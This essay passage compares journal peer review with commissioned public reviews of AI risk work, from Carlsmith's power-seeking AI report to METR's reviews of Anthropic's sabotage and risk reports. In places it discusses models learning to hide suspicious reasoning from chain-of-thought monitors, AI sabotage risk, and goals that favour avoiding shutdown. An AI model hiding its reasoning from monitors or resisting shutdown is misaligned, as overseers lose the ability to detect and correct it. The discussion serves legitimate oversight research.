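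The BMJ's reviewers did little better in a larger experiment ten years later. Researchers put nine major and five minor errors into three papers and invited more than 600 reviewers to assess them. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the failings of scholarly publishing, 418 to 522 people reviewed each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. The error they noticed most often was biased randomisation, where a trial doesn't assign patients to treatments purely by chance. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

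These averages slightly understate referees' ability, because a referee who finds one fatal flaw can reasonably recommend rejection and stop looking. That reason doesn't apply to the reviewers who would have let the papers through, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection.

Training peer reviewers doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the trials differed a good deal. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

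Adding referees looks more promising. An average of 2.58 errors out of nine means that a referee has about a 29% chance of noticing any particular one. If referees notice errors independently, the chance that at least one of n referees spots it is

1 − (1 − 0.29)ⁿ

The chance that at least one referee catches a given error is about 50% with two referees, 64% with three and 99% with thirteen. By this estimate, Open Philanthropy's many reviewers should have caught nearly every error.

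But the calculation is too generous, because some errors are hard for everyone to notice. Suppose 70% of referees would notice each of three errors and only 8.5% would notice each of the other six. The average referee would still find 2.6 of the nine. Thirteen referees would almost certainly find the three easy ones, but would have only a 68% chance of finding any given hard one. Two referees would have a 16% chance of finding it. Carlsmith's collection looks more like this second case. The lack of a proper analysis of uncertainty, which Bates pointed out in 2022, was apparently hard to see, since none of the twelve published reviewers made it a main objection.

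### Signing, publishing and paying

*The present and future of peer review* explains that people use "open peer review" for two separate practices, publishing the reports and revealing who wrote them. Open Philanthropy did both for ten of its reviewers and published the reports of another two without naming them.

In a trial published in 1999, the BMJ randomly chose which reviewers would have to let authors see their names. Of those, 35% declined to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. The editors found no significant difference in the quality of the reports and adopted signed reviews that same year. But in a similar trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, signed reports scored 5.5% higher for quality, and 245 of the 322 reviewers (76%) agreed to sign, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested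 reviewers*.

In 2010 the BMJ published a trial in which it told some reviewers that it might also post their signed reports on its website. Review quality again stayed about the same, though these reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer on each review. More than half of the people the editors approached declined to take part. *Open Evaluation*, a proposal for a fully public review system, takes the BMJ's results as some evidence that such openness may put reviewers off without making reviews much better.

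In the BMJ trials, "quality" means the score that editors gave each report on an eight-item scale, with questions such as whether the reviewer discussed the study's methods and gave evidence for the criticisms. High scores go to thorough reports with constructive comments, but a thorough report can still miss the main problem.

*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of published reports, examined five Elsevier journals that began publishing referees' reports next to accepted papers. Referees could not opt out, but they could choose whether to reveal their names. The study was not a randomised trial, and it covered 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews between 2010 and 2017. The share of invited referees who agreed to review fell from 43.6% before the change to 30.9% afterwards. Five similar journals that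 hadn't changed their policy showed the same decline, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the trend over time. Referees' recommendations didn't change significantly either.

Only 8.1% of these referees agreed to reveal their names, while ten of Carlsmith's thirteen reviewers (77%) did. The difference is probably due partly to who the reviewers were. Soares, Kokotajlo and Garfinkel already argued about AI risk in public under their own names, so they had little to lose by signing a review. An Elsevier referee had less to gain from signing, and the author might one day referee their work.

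Bravo and colleagues also found that referees who signed their reports had recommended acceptance much more often than those who didn't. Referees decided whether to sign after finishing their reports, so those who wrote favorable ones were probably more willing to be named. A collection of mostly signed reviews may be skewed in the same way. The signed reviews of Carlsmith's report included both the lowest and the highest estimates of risk, so signing didn't force reviewers into agreement, though it could still have softened their tone.

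Evidence on whether naming reviewers changes the tone of their reviews is mixed. In a survey cited by *The academic impact of Open Science*, most of twelve software-engineering reviewers said they would write more "bland and cautious" reviews if they lost their anonymity. They also said they would stick to technical points and avoid judging whether the work was new or interesting. Another study cited in the same overview counted the words reviewers use to express doubt, and found no appreciable difference between journals that required reviewers to give their names and journals that let them choose.

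Journals rarely pay referees, but two reported experiments with payment in 2025. *Critical Care Medicine* alternated between fortnights in which it offered invited reviewers $250 and fortnights in which it did not. About 53% accepted with the offer and 48% without it. The paid reports arrived roughly a day sooner, and their quality was no different. *Biology Open* paid £220 a report to a pool of reviewers who had promised to work fast, and authors got a first decision in about a week instead of more than a month. The promise may have sped up decisions more than the money did. These results don't suggest that the much higher fees Good Judgment paid its superforecasters improved their reviews, although nobody has tested fees that high.

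### Whether a second panel would agree

Besides finding errors, referees help journals and conferences decide what to accept. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, tested how repeatable those decisions were. They sent 166 submissions, about a tenth of the total, to two separate committees that didn't know which papers they shared. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26%).

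That sounds tolerable until one considers how few papers each committee accepted. If each had accepted 22.5% of its papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.225 × 0.775 ≈ 35%

The committees did better than a lottery, but not by a large margin. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. The organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if they had run the process again.

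Most of this disagreement is about papers of middling quality. Referees are much better at agreeing that a paper is bad than at choosing among decent ones. Passing peer review is therefore fairly good evidence that a paper isn't terrible, but much weaker evidence that it is better than a paper that was rejected.

Conference reviewing has come under more strain since then. NeurIPS had 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 21,575 in 2025, so it needs far more reviewers and can't choose them as carefully. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. The company has an interest in finding such text, and its software makes mistakes, but even half that share would be a lot. For a machine-learning researcher in 2026, the realistic alternative to a commissioned review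 is often a conference like these.

### From medicine and computing to philosophy

Medical papers make good test material because many of their errors can be checked, such as whether a trial assigned its patients by chance. Most of the complaints about a report like Carlsmith's were that a term was vague, a step had thin support or a framing was misleading, and informed people can disagree about whether those are faults. Someone could still run the experiment with philosophers by planting a word that changes its meaning halfway through an argument and counting how many referees notice. Until then, the figure of about 30% is at best a rough guide to how often philosophers catch outright mistakes, and it is weak evidence of how well they judge support for a contested premise.

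The BMJ's reviewers were particularly poor at noticing errors about a study's context, such as how it related to earlier work. This weakness does seem likely to carry over to reviews of AI risk reports. Catching such errors takes knowledge from outside the paper, and reviewers of a long argument about the future face the same difficulty whenever it summarises other people's forecasts or experiments. Open Philanthropy's form didn't ask reviewers to check for these errors, and ordinary referees, who are free to do so, apparently don't often check.

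The NeurIPS results are harder to transfer. Machine-learning papers usually report scores on shared tests, and philosophers have nothing similar, so philosophy referees might disagree even more. But philosophers are used to recommending papers whose conclusions they reject. Soares's estimate of the risk was almost four million times Thorstad's, yet both might have advised a journal to publish the report. The spread in the reviewers' probabilities measures disagreement about AI, whereas a NeurIPS committee votes on whether a paper is good enough to accept.

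The medical trials of signed reviews tested whether referees mind authors learning their names. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had to consider an organisation that funded several of their employers, which no BMJ reviewer faced. The trials therefore offer almost no reassurance that signed reviewers will be willing to offend funders, though they offer some about offending authors.

### The two procedures step by step

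Journals vary a lot, so the table describes a typical one. It also includes eLife, a life sciences journal that has published reviews without a verdict since 2023 and falls between the other two.

| Step | Typical journal | eLife | Open Philanthropy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | An editor, sometimes from names the author suggests | An editor | The organisation that employed the author |
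| Contact with the author | In writing, through the editor | In writing, through the editor | Direct, by email or phone |
| Who sees the reviews | Author and editor, though some journals publish them | Everyone | Everyone, if the reviewer agrees |
| Power to reject | The editor can reject at any stage | The editor can decline a paper only before review | None |
| Duty to revise | Yes, if the author wants the paper published | None | None |
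| Length of the work | Often about 10,000 words in philosophy | Flexible | No limit; Carlsmith's report runs to 57 pages |
| Time | About a month per report at the journals that Bravo and colleagues studied, and often a year or more in all | A few months to the first reviews | Under eight months from public draft to main collection |
| What a reader gets | A revised paper and the knowledge that it passed | The paper, the reviews and a short assessment | The report, the reviews, the author's replies and everyone's probabilities |

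Most of the differences come from who has to act on a criticism. Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he would like to be clearer about what counts as disempowerment, but the wording of premise 5 stayed the same. A journal editor reading that exchange would probably have asked to see the clearer wording before accepting the paper. In journal review somebody checks how authors respond to criticism, though referees can ask for silly changes as well as good ones, and authors often make them just to get the paper accepted.

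Journal readers rarely see what happened during review, though some journals publish their reviews. *The present and future of peer review* gives the example of *Collabra: Psychology*, which releases the review history when it publishes a paper. *Meta-Psychology* shows the whole process as it happens. Under *Collabra*'s policy, the harshest reviews may never appear, because they led the journal to reject the paper. Carlsmith's harshest reviews are online next to his report, and in August 2024 he uploaded a revised arXiv copy that links to them.

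Editors at eLife still reject many submissions before review. Once they send a paper out, the journal will publish it with its reviews, however negative, and the author can revise it, reply, or do neither. The editor and reviewers also write a short joint assessment, rating the importance of the findings and the strength of the evidence with words from a fixed list. The ratings for evidence range from "exceptional" to "inadequate".

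Carlsmith's collection has no equivalent of this assessment. He summarized the reviewers' main objections himself, in the table that accompanied the reviews, and most visitors probably read little else. There is no sign that he did it unfairly, but he was in a poor position to judge which objections to his own work had been answered. An outsider who had read all the reviews could have told readers that.

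eLife's experience also shows what it can cost to give up the verdict. Clarivate, the company that calculates journals' impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal), stopped indexing eLife in full in late 2024, and the journal lost its impact factor. Many universities and funders look at that number when they hire or promote, so an author might well prefer a journal that can say no. Reviews can be public, careful and signed, and still count for less with employers than a plain acceptance.

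### The same argument in a refereed book

Carlsmith's argument eventually went through an academic press too, which allows the nearest thing to a direct comparison of the two procedures. On 22 March 2023, Carlsmith (2023) announced that he had cut the report to less than half its length for an academic book, and he put the shorter version online. Oxford University Press published the book, *Essays on Longtermism*, almost two and a half years later, on 2 September 2025. It includes Carlsmith's 27-page chapter, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI". Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited the book, and the University of Oxford funded it.

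The editors presented the book as the first peer-reviewed collection on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. University presses normally send a proposal or manuscript to outside scholars and have a committee approve it, but there seems to be no public record of how many people refereed Carlsmith's chapter, what they asked him to change, or whether each chapter had its own referees. Far more information is public about the reviewing of the 2021 draft than about the reviewing of the version the university press published.

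Thorstad's 2026 paper takes the chapter's six premises, omitting the conditional clauses and adding labels. They match the summary in Carlsmith's June 2022 arXiv abstract almost word for word. The premises refer to "relevantly powerful and agentic" AI systems instead of APS systems, and the fourth refers to seeking power in "high-impact ways" without naming a sum of money. These changes are presentational. The argument still has six steps and a 2070 deadline, and its third premise still concerns misaligned systems that are "superficially attractive to deploy", the condition that Soares had disputed.

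The main change is in Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that he will live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity. In the passage he quotes from the chapter's conclusion, he puts it at more than 10%. He had already adopted that figure in May 2022, so the book's referees can't be responsible for it.

On this evidence, neither kind of review changed the basic structure of the argument. This finding is limited, because the referees may have improved the supporting text, where most of Garfinkel's objections would apply, and the public reviews may have influenced the shorter version before any referee saw it. These effects can't be separated with only one author and one argument. It would have helped if the press had released the referees' reports.

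Thorstad had put the probability of the catastrophe at one in five million, yet he co-edited a book containing a chapter that puts it above one in ten. He evidently thought that an argument could deserve publication even if its conclusion was wrong by a factor of half a million. An editor like that accepts a chapter for its scholarship, so the acceptance doesn't support the chapter's estimate.

The slow schedule also had a drawback, at least for the part of the argument about timing. In *Summary*, a digest of the shorter version that also draws on the long one, rileyharris (2023) noted that the Metaculus forecast for a "weakly general" AI system had moved from 2038 to 2027 by September 2023. The book was still two years from publication. Delay matters less for a philosophical claim about why an agent would want power, because the claim will be just as sound or unsound in ten years.

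### The case for journals

The strongest reason to prefer a journal is independence. An editor doesn't usually employ the author or fund the reviewers, and the editor's reputation suffers if the journal publishes bad papers. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had financial ties to both Carlsmith and several of his reviewers' institutions. Anonymity also makes journal referees more independent, because they can call a paper hopeless without worrying about their next grant application.

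In a small field, the independence is only partial. Greaves had directed the Global Priorities Institute, where Barrett and Thorstad had also worked. Tarsney, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, wrote or co-wrote two chapters of the same book. A funder or a press looking for philosophers qualified to judge arguments about the far future would keep finding them at the same few institutions. Independence should matter most where it makes reviewers harsher, but it is hard to imagine a journal referee being much harsher about Carlsmith's conclusion than Thorstad was in his signed review.

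A journal's power to refuse publication is harder to dismiss as a difference. Authors have to respond to referees, whereas a funder that has already published a report need not act on its reviews. Thorstad recalls that Open Philanthropy did not always act on the academic reviews it commissioned. He doesn't say which reviews, or whether it should have acted on them, and an unenthusiastic review can be mistaken. But Carlsmith conceded several points in 2021 without ever revising his report to reflect them, which fits Thorstad's complaint.

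A rejection has less force than it seems to, because the author can try another journal, and the NeurIPS results suggest that another set of referees will often decide differently. Rejecting Carlsmith's draft would also not have helped Open Philanthropy, which needed to decide how much to spend on AI safety whether or not the draft met an academic standard. Its process lacked a check on the corrections, which it could have added without a veto by asking Garfinkel to read the revised passages and say publicly whether they met his objections.

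Some evidence also favours journal review. The economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna followed submissions to four leading economics journals and found that papers with more favourable referee recommendations later received more citations. Referees can evidently recognise something about a paper that predicts citations, but not necessarily whether it is correct, since economists also cite papers that are influential and wrong. A warning about AI could likewise receive many citations without being any more accurate.

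Acceptance by a journal or press also gives a work standing. Many academics won't read a long report without it, because they can't check everything and need some filter. Thorstad's 2026 paper lists people who defend concerns about existential risk from AI, and it puts Carlsmith's 2021 report under "policy reports", apart from the "academic papers". This is a small sign of how academics classify such work. An economist or computer scientist who had never heard of Open Philanthropy would have more reason to open a book from Oxford University Press than an Open Philanthropy report.

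Even so, the report got serious attention from philosophers long before the book existed. Thorstad calls Carlsmith's a leading formulation of the argument and cites the two versions side by side. He also mentions a paper by Adam Bales, forthcoming in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, that separates three notions of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Garfinkel had complained in 2021, in a few paragraphs of his review, that "disempowerment" was unclear. The point took years to reach a journal, but there it became a full analysis that other philosophers can build on.

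Length helps in the same way. Thorstad uses the space to test the counting argument in Turner and colleagues' theorem, which holds that most possible goals favour staying on. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different sheep. By the same count, most goals would now favour entering Dreamland. If that is right, designers could easily fix the problem by adding a Dreamland. But if a clever agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, counting states is not a good guide to what it would do. A reviewer is unlikely to develop this argument in answer to question 8 on a form that allows short answers.

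### The case for public commissioning

Publication in a journal shows readers that a paper passed review. Carlsmith's collection shows that Aschenbrenner accepted the figure for alignment difficulty and rejected the one for premise 5, and it includes his reasons and Carlsmith's reply. This is far more useful than an acceptance to anyone who has to act on the argument. Publishing the replies also lets readers catch mistakes in them, as Kokotajlo did when Carlsmith had misread him. In journal review, normally only the author, the referee and the editor would see such a misreading.

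Public reviews are useful only if people read them, and Carlsmith's team never expected many people to. A reader with an hour to spare will look at the table of probabilities, which range from almost nothing to 77%, and not know whom to believe. A good editor weighs the conflicting reviews for the reader. But the NeurIPS committees did this too, and they disagreed about half of the papers they accepted. Public reviews at least let readers see that the reviewers disagree.

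Public commissioning can also handle work that journals don't want. Few philosophy journals would consider a 57-page paper, and Thorstad's remark that referees would make him remove his personal probabilities suggests that they might have made Carlsmith remove his six. Removing them would have made the report more respectable but harder to argue with, since those numbers let readers see that Wallace and Anonymous 1 reached the same 2% by opposite routes.

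The danger is that this freedom extends to work that journals reject for good reason. A funder can commission friendly reviews of a bad report and publish them with a table, and the result can look as thorough as Carlsmith's collection. Open Philanthropy guarded against this by asking known opponents for reviews, but the procedure didn't require it to. A journal's rules at least constrain an editor who would like to be lenient, though the planted-error trials show that many errors still get through.

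Only 35.8% of the people invited by the journals that Bravo and colleagues studied agreed to review, and the rate was falling. Those referees were busy volunteers whose reports usually bring them no credit. A funder can pay reviewers and offer them a public exchange with an author who answers them at length.

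## Other AI risk reports reviewed in public

Open Philanthropy had offered critics a public exchange before Carlsmith's reviewers filled in their forms. Carlsmith's colleague Tom Davidson published two long reports in the first half of 2021. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review both, and Davidson published a response to each review.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, March 2021) estimated when people would develop AGI by comparing it with earlier technologies. Its central estimate was a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100. Davidson repeats this figure in his next report's summary, which Open Philanthropy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

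Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who studies reasoning about uncertainty, called Davidson's report "the most serious attempt to estimate when AGI will be developed" that he had seen. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser also reviewed it. According to Davidson, these reviewers mostly criticized his use of probability, saying that his numbers were too precise and that he should have used more than one probability measure.

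Someone who took that advice might give AGI by 2100 a probability range of 5% to 40% and decline to choose one number. If a grant looked worthwhile at every value in the range, she would make it. If it looked worthwhile only above 25%, she couldn't decide from her beliefs alone. Carlsmith's form required a single number. She could have explained her range in a comment, but the table of probabilities would have shown a dash or a number she didn't believe.

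In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (June 2021), Davidson estimated at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause the world economy to grow by more than 30% in a year before 2100. It has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to his accompanying post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Two reviewers gave much lower probabilities, and he explained in his responses why he still disagreed.

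A forum reader described some of the reviews as a "strong negative assessment". Davidson objected that Halpern, Hájek and Strasser's complaints were about precision and left open whether his estimates were too high or too low. A table like Carlsmith's prevents some arguments of this kind, because readers can see who gave a lower figure than the author. It wouldn't have helped much here, because these reviewers doubted that single figures were appropriate.

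Open Philanthropy had asked for reviews of drafts, so the published reports may already contain corrections that the reviewers prompted, and readers can't easily identify them. Carlsmith's reviewers assessed a text that was already public, so it is much easier to see how little he changed.

### Criticism by prize

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy tried a different way to pay for criticism, the AI Worldviews Contest. It offered prizes for essays with new considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that the contest drew 135 entries and that six winners shared $225,000, in two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. That is about $1,700 per entry, far less than the superforecasters' contract cost per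 reviewer, though the other 129 entries won nothing.

The judges in this contest gave credences, but entrants didn't have to. Open Philanthropy announced beforehand that the judges' estimates ranged from 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from 5% to 50% for an existential catastrophe if people developed AGI by 2070. Entrants therefore knew roughly what they were arguing against. They could also choose which part of it to attack, whereas reviewers using Carlsmith's form had to go through every premise, including those they had no strong opinion about.

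Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for an argument about interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, or to kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be high. Rates weren't high, so either investors were wrong or AI of this kind wasn't close. The usual reply is that investors had barely considered the possibility. Commenting on Open Philanthropy's forum announcement, one reader said that anyone could see this without looking at interest rates. Another doubted that rates would rise at all, because people who hoped for longer lives or feared missing out on great wealth might save more.

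The writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a rebuttal when the essay first appeared but didn't think to enter it in the contest, so readers who come to the essay through the list of winners may not find it. Carlsmith's collection is better in this respect because it keeps objections and replies together.

Mowshowitz also complained that nobody could tell which points in the winning essays the judges had found useful, which had only clarified a disagreement, and which they had rejected. According to the announcement, the judges didn't endorse every argument and sometimes rewarded an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they didn't accept. Bates won a third prize for his essay on uncertainty, which contained a 1.6% figure that readers had disputed for months. The announcement doesn't indicate whether the judges agreed with him about that figure. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably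 have chosen different winners, much as the NeurIPS committees chose differently when they judged the same papers.

The contest seems to have changed few minds at Open Philanthropy. When a reader asked how its views had shifted, Schukraft replied that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", at least among the judges. He wasn't surprised that the winners were less worried about AI than the judges, since the contest had asked for challenges to Open Philanthropy's view. Some readers were still upset, because they took the list to mean that the organisation now considered the problem less urgent. One asked for the judges' updated probabilities, which would have shown how their views had changed.

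Unlike entrants who wanted Open Philanthropy to worry less, Marius Hobbhahn argued that people who relied on Ajeya Cotra's model should expect transformative AI sooner than she did. His essay criticised her report. Carlsmith had used its estimate of when transformative AI would arrive for premise 1. The essay didn't win, and a commenter who admired it noted that it had attracted a single comment. Even a thorough unpaid critic may get no reply from the author, which is less likely when the author's employer has commissioned the criticism.

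Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't previously funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's later work. As with the reviewers who worked for its grantees, the financial tie doesn't seem to have led to agreement. The median superforecaster in the tournament was far less worried about extinction than the contest's judges were about catastrophe, although the questions differed.

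### A report that the public can read only in part

Reviewers of Open Philanthropy's reports had the same text as other readers. AI companies also write reports on the risks of their own systems, but much of the evidence is secret because it would help competitors or could help people who want to misuse the systems. An outside reviewer can see the evidence and tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusions, but readers then have to trust the reviewer.

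In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), including Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, considered whether two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations it might have later. It released the report with two reviews, one by two members of its own staff and the other by METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

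METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR and Anthropic worked together. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft, marking the passages it planned to remove from the public version. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also supplied its internal review, samples of data from its own tests, and evidence it had used earlier to judge how capable Opus 4 was.

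METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions on which it expected its judgement to depend, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One concerned the reasoning that these models write out before they answer, which people can monitor for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out, and monitors will learn less from what remains. Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report as a result.

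This is the clearest case in these reviews of a reviewer getting an author to correct a fact. A referee with only the manuscript would have had little chance of finding the mistake, because the evidence was in Anthropic's records. Carlsmith's reviewers could not have made a correction like this, because hardly anything in his report depended on private information.

METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether the answers were true, and Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies. One interview with a volunteer is a weak check. When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had assumed Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its own current practices "would not be robust to a developer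 trying to game the review".

Anthropic's report changed a good deal before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with it, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone. Unlike Carlsmith, Anthropic could still fix its report before publishing it, and it knew METR's remaining complaints would appear the same day.

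METR gave a verdict, which Carlsmith's reviewers were not asked to do. It rated whether the evidence for each of the report's main claims was adequate and whether the reasoning was sound. It separately rated whether it agreed with each claim, so it could accept a conclusion while faulting the argument for it. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims behind it.

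METR gave no probabilities. Its executive summary describes the risk from the two models as "low", and a later page describes the risk from Anthropic's own use of Opus 4 as "very low". A reader can't tell whether METR meant two different levels of risk.

METR also read the report with and without the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and judged that Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance between its commercial interests and the public's interest in knowing. The only removed details that mattered to METR's conclusions were about differences between the models, including how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said more about these details in the public version. But METR couldn't verify the estimates of computing power directly, so METR, and the public in turn, had to rely on Anthropic for them.

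### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic has since made outside review part of its formal rules. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It must have at least one outside organisation review a report if two conditions both hold:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic has concluded can replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or has dramatically sped up AI progress.
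- The report is "significantly redacted", so that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic decides whether a model meets the capability condition. The chief executive, the board, the officer in charge of the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that appoints some of the board) can declare a report significantly redacted. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and could object if they thought the public version left out too much. But these conditions don't require outside review for a heavily redacted report on a model just below the capability threshold, or for a lightly redacted report on a highly capable model.

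The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Anthropic gave it this power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026). This partly separates the person who picks the reviewer from the person whose work is reviewed. Open Philanthropy had no such separation in 2021.

The reviewers must be experts on how tests of AI systems can give misleading results, and they must have reasons to be candid. Anthropic shouldn't choose a team whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

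Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. They must discuss the report's information and reasoning, any claims they dispute, and ways to reduce the risk. They must also assess the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. They can publish anything else they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment, since no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

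### The reviews of 2026

METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's reports between March and November 2026. Their terms differed, and the table compares the reviews for which METR has disclosed what control Anthropic had over the text.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot report | Unredacted report, internal evidence, written answers, one interview | Could check it for confidential information |
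| 8 May 2026 | Section on automated research, February report | Unpublished evidence and written answers | Could redact it or veto publication |
| 20 October 2026 | Section on misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report only | Could redact it or veto publication |
| 5 November 2026 | Section on automated research, August report | Private version of the report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

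Anthropic removed nothing from the reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and 20 October 2026, and it never used its veto on a review that METR finished. That is mildly reassuring, but a reviewer who knows that the company can stop publication may soften a draft without being asked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions. They add that they had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced better access for evaluators, and that they expected different terms in future. The veto they describe doesn't fit the freedom to publish in Anthropic's policy, presumably because Anthropic had arranged this review voluntarily and the policy's terms didn't apply.

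In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR explains in the full document that it received five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one of a revised draft, and recommended that readers use the earlier one. Journals usually publish only the corrected paper. If METR had reviewed only the revised draft, the public record would not include the original mistakes or METR's reasons for objecting to them.

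The harshest review, published in May, was METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It concerns Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. It had reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

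METR found several weaknesses in this survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would give the same answer as one who thought it was nearly zero. Even a unanimous "unlikely" would therefore be weak evidence that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people write any percentage, as Open Philanthropy's form did in 2021.

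Anthropic asked the five employees who had originally given higher answers to clarify them, but didn't contact those whose answers were already low. METR had no evidence that anyone had pressed the five, though it thought such follow-ups could push answers in one direction. It also learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so fifteen people, not sixteen, had put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report, and published one review with the complaint and another without it.

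METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim, but agreed with the claim because of other evidence. This included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field of research. A journal editor who received such a review would probably ask the author for better evidence before publishing. Anthropic had already published its report, so METR's review could only warn readers not to rely on the survey.

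METR had also relied on public use in March, when it wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been available for weeks without a major incident. This evidence doesn't exist before a model is released, so a reviewer who reports earlier has to judge the company's argument without it. Anthropic writes in its policy that it hopes outside reviews will eventually finish before the board sees the report. That would make the reviews more useful for deciding whether to release a model, and probably less favourable.

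So far the reviews have come out much later than the policy's 30-day limit. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) dates the 186-page report to 14 August, and METR's reviews of its two sections appeared 67 and 83 days afterwards. The May review took nine weeks from the day METR officially began. The limit runs from when a reviewer receives the report, and Anthropic only asks reviewers to meet it, so none of these reviews broke a rule. But a new report is due every three to six months, so a review that takes nearly three months may come out just before the report it covers is replaced.

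The November review used by far the most information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a companion report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

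According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered this from the published text. METR could tell readers roughly how large the understatement was, but redactions kept it from sharing some of the evidence and limited how much detail it could give about its own estimates.

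Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who had commented on early drafts of Carlsmith's report, replied publicly the same day. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made it harder for others to check its work. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. Carlsmith also replied publicly to his reviewers, but readers can't weigh McCandlish's reply in the same way because they don't know what Anthropic removed.

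### Who controls the reviewer's access

According to KSL, METR takes no payment for these reviews and is funded by donations. Companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its evaluations and other research. METR can't do its work unless Anthropic gives it access, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers needed nothing from Open Philanthropy to criticise his report, even if some of them hoped for grants.

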